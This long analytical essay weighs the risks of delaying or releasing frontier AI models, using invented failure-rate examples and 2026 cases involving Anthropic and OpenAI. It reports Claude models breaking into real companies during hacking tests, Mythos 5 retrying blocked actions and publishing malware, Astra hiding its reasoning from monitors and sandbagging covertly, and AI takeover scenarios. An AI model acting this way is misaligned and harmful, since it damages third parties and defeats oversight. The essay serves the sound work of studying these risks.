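In an invented example, a model gives a dangerous reply in 4.2% of its conversations with distressed users. A trial with selected users includes 50 such conversations, and about 2 of them include a dangerous reply. After general release there are 100,000 such conversations, and about 4,200 do. A company that accepted the flaw because of the trial would now have to accept 2,000 times as much harm.

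The trial could also miss a flaw. If the model failed once in 10,000 conversations, 50 conversations would almost certainly include no failures, but 100,000 would include about 10. Even a trial with no failures would be weak evidence that failures are rare, since a model that fails in 5% of conversations still has about an 8% chance of completing 50 without a failure.

For catastrophes, the important number is the chance of at least one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each task has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is then about 1% over 10,000 tasks and about 63% over a million.

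These totals overstate what the release adds, because many of the new users would otherwise have used an older model. If the older model in the example failed 5% of the time, the release would cut failures in those 100,000 conversations from 5,000 to 4,200. But a better model also attracts new users, and people trust it with bigger jobs. Anthropic wrote in April that serious harm from misalignment would be more likely if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight.

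The failure rate in such a calculation has to come from real use. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 handled only 58% of Anthropic's simulated self-harm conversations appropriately, but Anthropic's experts designed those conversations to be difficult, so the model doesn't necessarily fail 42% of distressed people. To predict the number of real failures, a company needs to know how often people talk to the model about self-harm and how well it responds in a representative sample of those conversations. Hard tests are more useful for comparing two models, or the same model in two products.

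### What a trial with security teams can show

Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so they had little reason to talk to it about an eating disorder. The limited release also didn't include children, and even a trial on claude.ai would officially exclude them because the site is for adults only. Children are more likely to use the model through another company's product, such as a homework app.

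Evidence about ordinary office work is somewhat better, because security engineers and Anthropic's own staff also give the model long tasks on a computer. Some of the problems they find will affect all users. In one session that Anthropic describes, an employee asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a program that produced a revenue report. The model wrote that it had verified the result "end-to-end", but it had run only partial checks. The employee immediately ran the program, and it failed.

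A programmer can discover such a mistake within a minute, but someone who asks for a summary of a 90-page lease might not discover it until months later, in a dispute with the landlord. The general public may also have fewer backups and know less about what an AI agent can delete. Wider access can therefore make failures worse as well as more numerous, and a company cannot learn how much worse from a trial among experts. Extending that trial would not help much, but the company could learn more from a second one with ordinary users.

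### The company's own app and everyone else's

How often people encounter a flaw also depends on which product they use. On claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt corrects some of Fable 5's behavior. Other companies that build on the model write their own instructions or use none. The table shows how many unsafe answers Fable 5 gave per 10,000 single test requests, calculated from Anthropic's results.

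| Type of request | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests of all kinds | 306 | 149 |
| Possible risk of suicide or self-harm | 66 | 5 |
| Possible risk from disordered eating | 212 | 33 |

These are still test results, but they show that the same model can be several times safer in one product than in another.

The claude.ai system prompt directs users to another organization's helpline because the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, has discontinued its own. Without that instruction, the model may still recommend the discontinued one. Mythos 5 tends to give specific advice on using illegal drugs when the person seems likely to take them anyway. On claude.ai, Anthropic told Fable 5 to withhold doses, timing and combinations, but still give information that could save a life in an emergency.

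Anthropic requires business customers who serve minors to add extra safeguards, but it only encourages extra safeguards for people in distress. A developer might tell the model to always take the user's side, which could plausibly make matters worse. Anthropic's results for claude.ai therefore cannot establish premise 3 for a general release that includes products built by its business customers.

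Anthropic's safeguards have not covered every way of reaching its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats ran without those filters for eleven months, until April 2026. This happened before Fable 5 existed, but it shows that a company has to check where a classifier is running as well as how well it works.

### Sabotage inside other organizations

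A misaligned model could also do great harm through a single well-placed act. Anthropic assesses this risk by listing pathways, which are specific ways a model could raise the chance of a later catastrophe. For each pathway, it considers whether the model would try and whether the attempt would succeed. Anthropic's monitoring and security make success less likely inside the company, but they protect other organizations much less.

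Two pathways concern those organizations. Anthropic listed both in its February 2026 Risk Report. It left them out of the April assessment of Mythos Preview, a model few outsiders could use, but considered them for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which it released to everyone.

One remaining risk is that the model undermines research at another large AI developer. For example, it might do subtly bad work on a safety project, so that the developer's next model is more dangerous than its staff believe. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because it had found no sign of harmful goals and its terms forbid rival developers from using the model to build their own. One of Fable 5's new classifiers also makes the model less useful for that work.

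The model might occasionally try to undermine another developer's research in an unusual situation, but Anthropic thought this was somewhat unlikely to happen where it could do the most damage. Anthropic also expected that the developer would probably notice, because the model would reveal the attempt in its visible reasoning or carry it out clumsily, but considered this protection weak. In Anthropic's tests, the models tended to view Anthropic more favorably than other developers, but this bias did not extend to sabotage.

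In the other pathway, the model undermines decisions in a major government. It could shape the information that reaches senior officials or exploit flaws in critical systems. Anthropic expected governments, especially legislatures, to adopt AI cautiously, partly because AI models are not known for being highly reliable.

On these grounds Anthropic kept its overall rating at very low. It also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which the public could already use, and concluded that their differences did not significantly increase the risk from either pathway.

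The reasoning is sensible, but it depends on conditions that Anthropic doesn't control. If governments come to rely on AI, their caution will no longer offer much protection. Wider access also increases the risk from a model with no lasting goals. In April, Anthropic judged that such a model might, in rare cases, misbehave just when it had an opportunity to do serious damage. Each important organization that adopts the model adds more of these opportunities.

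### Claude models break into real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into three organizations. In September it published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident.

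All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They were not told which systems were off limits. They ran without the usual safeguards against hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure their full ability.

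| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's system, collected passwords and read one person's private information | Assumed the system was part of the exercise, which it had tried to abandon |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded user data | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it had permission |
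| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Thought the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realized its mistake |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used a password it obtained to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. The model set out to upload its software to PyPI, the public site where most programmers get Python packages. It first reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it judged necessary to open an account. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

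To test how sincere the mistake was, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but was about as likely to continue as before. It gave up its original way of uploading the software only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the live internet.

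The effect of reminders faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted an instruction to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90% of the time if the instruction came right before its next action, but 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although it found no sign that they had hidden goals or tried to conceal what they had done. The configuration error let the models reach the internet, but it does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing a real company.

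The incidents show why a model's own conduct needs attention separate from misuse. The testers had asked for an attack on a fictional company, so vetting them more carefully would not have protected the real companies. Configuring the test correctly would not always be enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorized actions.

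### How far this applies to ordinary use

Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It tested part of this claim by giving models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not finish without leaving a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5 tried to leave in about 60% of runs, compared with 35% for Opus 4.8 and 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The September version, Mythos 5.1, did not try in any run.

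In simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Another AI was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these are not real-world rates. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it seemed to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

Anthropic released Fable 5 believing that its underlying model was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8, but in these later tests that model did clearly worse. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because they did not include an impossible hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether the target was real.

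One cause may have been Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained the first on impossible tasks, rewarding it only for accepting failure. It left those tasks out of the second version's training and penalized that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic expected customers to agree, so it released that version.

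Anthropic now considers leaving out this training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. A company preparing a model for wide release has a reason to make it persistent and easy to use, and doing so can worsen misalignment before release.

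In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A low risk may still be acceptable, and the rating covers more than the public use of Fable 5. But Anthropic had relied on the earlier rating when it released the model about two months before.

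METR checked the relevant part of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

### How safeguards affect other risks

A safeguard against one risk can reduce another. Anthropic built Fable 5's hacking classifiers to stop criminals, but found that they would also have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, in which models acted recklessly. The classifiers would have triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic showed them only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps.

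A monitor that Anthropic had designed mainly to catch sabotage would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it misclassified everything as simulated based on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

There is less evidence that the classifiers work during everyday tasks. Anthropic tested them on the hacking incidents but did not report whether they would have caught the attempts to leave a sandbox during ordinary programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has another classifier that can check each action before the model takes it. That classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, but only 7% of the internal research model's actions in a separate incident. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action another way,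 but these workarounds were simple, and Anthropic expected the classifier to stop most of them.

Safeguards can also create risks. Fable 5's classifiers block some defensive work, so Anthropic recommended that security professionals apply for access to Opus 4.8 for such tasks. A hospital's security team might then have to use a weaker model to test whether a flaw in its network is dangerous. If the flaw goes unfixed for longer because of this, the safeguard has increased the risk of the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. ALICE, a company that tested the safeguards, found that they blocked borderline tasks inconsistently, which makes it harder for defenders to plan around them.

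The overall effect on cyberattacks depends on how many attackers the classifiers stop and how much defensive work they delay. Anthropic's launch tests measured how hard the safeguards were to break, but not how many flaws defenders would leave unfixed because the safeguards delayed their work.

The claude.ai system prompt has a similar but smaller drawback. Fable 5 refused 0.45% of harmless test questions about suicide and self-harm with the prompt, and none without it. Those refusals could affect people trying to help a friend.

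## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: releases delayed over hacking ability

OpenAI also delayed two models in 2026 over their hacking ability. In June it limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and in August it held back GPT-6 Astra under its own safety policy. Both models reached the public within weeks. The government's approval of GPT-5.6 is very weak evidence for premise 1, that every other risk was acceptable. For Astra, OpenAI made a fair case that it had contained the hacking risk, but it also reported that the new model was harder to monitor than the old one.

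### The White House asks for a delay

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days of access to models with advanced hacking abilities before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026). Taking part is voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that officials had until August to set up a classified process for assessing those abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

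GPT-5.6 was ready before that process was. In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

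OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on June 26. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in steps, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. It was also less concerned than the government. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that the model fell short of the Critical level in OpenAI's policy.

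The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran the review, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, which could mean changes to the model, its safeguards or only its plans. Brad Smith of Microsoft complained that the United States was regulating AI without clear, transparent rules. This case supports his complaint, because the government had not yet explained how its review process would work.

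### What the approval covered

The order is about hacking. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that officials worried foreign militaries or intelligence services would use such models to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-5.6 as stronger in biology and at working on its own, and The Next Web lists biology among the strengths that drew the government's attention. Officials may therefore have looked at more than hacking, although the order did not call for it.

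The approval of GPT-5.6 removed one obstacle to its release, but it did not show that the model gave good advice to a suicidal user or respected limits on its work. OpenAI still had to assess both of these itself.

The approval also left some questions about hacking open. Twelve days after the public release, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. The public release did not cause the break-in, but the incident shows why a government worried about spies also needs to consider what a model might attack without being told to.

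### OpenAI holds back Astra

After the incident, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks to improve its internal safeguards. Then, on the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

To follow its policy on Critical models, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, isolated its testing environments and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Model Meets Its ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that OpenAI delayed both development and launch while it tested safeguards against "cyber misuse and unauthorized model actions". Anthropic had set a narrower condition for Mythos-level models, covering only misuse.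 OpenAI probably went further because of the break-in at Hugging Face.

Within days, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated one level lower, at High. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes two tiers of access in the Daybreak program. The Blue tier gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its external safeguards, and the Red tier gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber. In a test of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%, the Blue version to 2% and ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. Removing the external safeguards hardly changed the result, which suggests that Sol's own training accounted for most of the refusals.

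Anthropic had given defenders the model it was withholding from the public. OpenAI gave them an improved version of an older model, so OpenAI's program could help defenders prepare but could not show how Astra would behave when they used it.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI's experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reported a smaller but still large advance. Success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to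 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

### OpenAI's case for the release

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 27 days after announcing the possible Critical rating. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access "over the coming days". The limited stage was too short to reveal much about slow or rare harms.

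OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, including requests for code that proves a flaw is exploitable. Much like Fable 5's, its classifiers check conversations in two stages for signs of hacking or weapons work. If an account looks risky, OpenAI can switch it to a version of Astra that refuses more requests. Vetted defenders can apply for fewer restrictions.

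OpenAI also added a monitor for misalignment. It reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be doing something the user did not authorize. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it reacts. For some requests from outside developers, it can send a warning but cannot stop the model.

The evidence that these safeguards resist misuse is fairly good. OpenAI's automated attackers found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Even without the outer safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI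 designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

OpenAI's leaders decided, after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards were enough for a public launch. As with Fable 5, the dangerous ability remained in the model.

### Better behavior, but less visible reasoning

OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of OpenAI's tests support this, but two results in the table were worse for Astra. Both concern how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning. Lower is better in every row.

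| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside its assignment during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Drew a flag for serious misbehavior in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
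| Followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning, at medium length | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of math problems it could solve without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last two rows matter because OpenAI's monitors check the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A model could hide a bad plan if it can control what it writes there, and the monitors have less to check if it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

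OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to attack a planted target. When the instructions also mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack. Monitoring worked less well for sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to sandbag covertly on questions about dangerous knowledge. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

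OpenAI released Astra anyway because OpenAI's tests showed that the model was less likely to misbehave in the first place. That trade is reasonable if the tests are accurate, but Astra often recognized that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a nearly final version. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at one of its higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples. Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

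OpenAI partly answered this by setting aside the cases in its simulation of coding work where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check also depends on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI had just found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models.

Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol also makes Astra look better, because Sol had taken part in a real break-in. A model can behave much better than Sol and still be too reckless. In the cases flagged as serious, Astra had done things like taking a secret key from a running service to read a company's Slack messages, when the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications.

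The UK AI Security Institute found a more serious problem when it gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise, for example by inventing a false identity and offering malicious code to a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how often it would attack real targets. Mythos 5 had reasoned similarly before it published malicious software on the real internet.

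OpenAI included these results in its system card on the day of the release. On September 28 the institute (AISI) also reported that Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra may still be better aligned in most respects, but it did worse on this test, which resembles the incidents that had just caused real damage.

OpenAI assessed misalignment for a general release, as premise 1 requires. Its judgment that the risk was acceptable is open to dispute, and the delay may have been too short to settle whether that judgment was right. The institute ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks.

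### Biology and user wellbeing

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons, the same rating as GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the model might give novices meaningful help in making known weapons. Astra scored 55.8% on a set of questions about problems in virus laboratories, while a group of virology experts had averaged 22.1%. Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level, which concerns new weapons. OpenAI called those thresholds preliminary and had set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

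When the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio checked the safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in six still got some kind of answer. OpenAI worries less about single answers because it expects an attacker would need repeated help with many steps. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

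Premise 1 is easier to accept here than for misalignment. OpenAI had set a threshold for the risk and judged which safeguards the risk required, and the safeguards had improved. The sandbagging experiment raises one doubt. It suggests that OpenAI might not have noticed if Astra had hidden its abilities in the biology tests, though it gives no reason to think that Astra did.

OpenAI tested user wellbeing by simulating long conversations with people in distress. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, which OpenAI had promised to start testing. It also did better in all six categories of a test for users under 18, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

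These results suggest that replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra made ChatGPT somewhat safer for vulnerable people. OpenAI used unusually difficult cases, as Anthropic did in its self-harm tests, so the results do not show how many people Astra will still harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a worse result would not automatically have stopped the release.

### The UK's hardest hacking test

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a study of how the two models performed against Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, experts spent five months building the network with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cybersecurity agency. They followed good security practice and did not plant any vulnerabilities.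 The institute had expected the network to withstand attacks for some time.

GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power.

The test conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut it out, so the test does not show that either model could break into any well-run company.

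The institute's test also does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work. The institute removed them so that refusals would not hide what the models could do, whereas a member of the public would first have to get past the refusals and the classifiers. To measure how well the safeguards work, testers would have to attack the same network with the public version and record how often they were stopped.

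The result still matters for premise 2 because it shows what could happen if the safeguards fail. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for Astra, or stole its weights, could break into a hardened network for the price of a restaurant meal. A safeguard that was good enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never passed the test, may not be good enough for Astra. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical, so the test confirmed its reason for the delay but was not evidence that the delay had ended too early. Defenders have to prepare either way, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

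### How the delays began and ended

The table compares OpenAI's two delays with Anthropic's.

| | Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided on the delay | Anthropic, at its own discretion | OpenAI, at the White House's request | OpenAI, under its written policy |
| Dates | April 7 to June 9 | June 26 to July 9 | August 7 to September 3 |
| Who had access meanwhile | Security partners | About 20 approved companies | OpenAI staff and selected testers |
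| What ended it | New safeguards on a successor model | Government approval | New safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |

Outsiders could check the Astra delay against a written policy, which they could not do for Anthropic's voluntary delay. But in both cases the company decided when its own safeguards were good enough. The government made that decision for GPT-5.6, and it revealed less about its reasons than either company did. Its future reviews may be no more open, since the order calls for a classified process.

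Both companies published long accounts of the remaining risks, but OpenAI made more of the problems easy for a casual reader to find. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026), a short summary published on launch day, lists the decline in monitoring as one of its seven main points. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 had left most of the problems to the system card. But OpenAI added some important cautions only after customers had the model. On September 9 it expanded its discussion of the alignment tests to explain that a lack of failures in them did not prove Astra was reliable elsewhere.

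OpenAI also promised that, for future models, it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned. This could lead it to block a release for reasons unrelated to hacking, but OpenAI did not specify the limit in the system card.

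## The case for releasing before every problem is solved

Every general-purpose model so far has had known flaws, so a rule that developers must fix all of them before release would forbid release altogether. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its written reasoning gave monitors less to check than GPT-5.6 Sol's had, and Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the model sometimes took reckless actions.

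More time would not always help, either. Some repairs make another flaw worse. For example, the claude.ai system prompt reduced Fable 5's unsafe answers about self-harm but also made it refuse a few harmless questions. Other flaws appear only once the public has the model. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which made threats and tried to seduce users, and ChatGPT, whose safeguards people bypassed within a day of launch. The Centre still wants tests before release but considers them insufficient.

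Delaying a release can also leave people with a worse model. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm. If those results hold in real conversations, each week of delay to fix Astra's other problems would have left distressed ChatGPT users with a model that handled such conversations less well.

### What delay costs

The biggest drawback of delaying a release may be losing the good that people would have done with the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slower development, but in it Anthropic's chief executive writes that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because it was delayed. But holding back a chatbot for two months doesn't delay cures by two months, particularly if medical researchers can get access in the meantime.

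The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his models, he judges the timing by what is good for people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. His argument concerns systems far more powerful than Fable 5.

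Delay also leaves some defenders without tools. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its partners could use the model to search their own software for flaws, but a small hospital outside the program could not. The partners' head start may be short. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that models anyone can download are six to nine months behind the strongest closed ones. The think tank therefore expects a downloadable model with Mythos's dangerous abilities within a year. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that, according to two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity.

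Stimson would rather spend the effort on repairing software faster and making systems harder to attack. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, while tightening access to AI models.

A company that delays a release alone may lose sales without preventing much harm. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei said the choice had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic's lost sales give other companies a reason not to follow its example, even though they are not a loss to the public.

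### When insiders have better models than everyone else

A more unusual objection is that delaying public release may increase the risk of an AI takeover. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might escape human control. The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from mid-2026, covers takeover by a misaligned AI and by a small group of people whom an AI serves. The author calls the note unpolished and might change position. The argument runs as follows:

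1. A company starts using a new model internally, and the model does AI research.
2. That research produces a more capable successor. The first model helps determine the successor's goals, so if the first model is misaligned, the successor may be too.
3. After one or more rounds of this, a successor is capable of taking over if the company releases it. The takeover may happen only after release, but its cause lies in the earlier internal use.
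4. By then, the company probably can't keep the successor from the public. The model may appear safe in tests, outmaneuver the people trying to restrain it or escape. Competitors may also put pressure on the company to release it, or thieves may steal it.
5. Safety efforts should therefore concentrate on the point when a company hands its research over to a model. A check just before public release comes too late.
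6. Meanwhile, delaying the public version leaves society with less understanding of what AI can do and less time to react. It also keeps useful tools from outside safety researchers and concentrates power in the company.

The author concludes that a company should not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal deployment. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, so 2030 would be much too late to stop one of its descendants from killing people.

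Companies have started taking the first two steps. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for work such as coding and generating data. The model seemed more powerful than Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions, so it was not necessarily holding back a finished product. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November the company had said it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

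If AI research accelerates, a delay of fixed length will matter more. The online essay *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from an AI Futures forecast of how many times faster software research would go with the newest model and with older ones.

| Forecast date | Newest internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
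| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a three-month delay, insiders would work about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028 and about 20 times as fast in May 2029. These numbers are speculative, and the essay's author expects them to overstate the gap, because AI will probably speed up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

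The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people would learn what they need to know from public access. Public use exposed GPT-4o's flattery, but the most alarming evidence of misalignment in 2026 came largely from company records and government tests, including the record of Mythos 5 publishing malicious software. Millions of people could have used Fable 5 for office work without learning of that incident. To learn how a company's models behave inside the company, outsiders need access to its records and staff as well as its products.

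### What the AI Futures note concedes

The author accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term. Over the next one to five years, the effect is less clear, because public use helps people understand the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the longer term, the author thinks delay is probably harmful, since the greatest dangers may come from technologies that future AI invents, and a society that has had more time to prepare would handle them better.

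The answer may also differ by risk. Defending against biological weapons is probably harder than defending against hacking, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing hacking requests does. The author concedes that the best protection against misuse might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have a large advantage. That would be expensive and take discipline. If a company later closed the gap all at once, society might be less prepared than if the public models had improved gradually.

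The concession about AI research is more damaging. Competitors can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its answers. This brings dangerous systems closer and shrinks the lead that the top company might have used to be careful. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside", but guesses that the benefits are greater.

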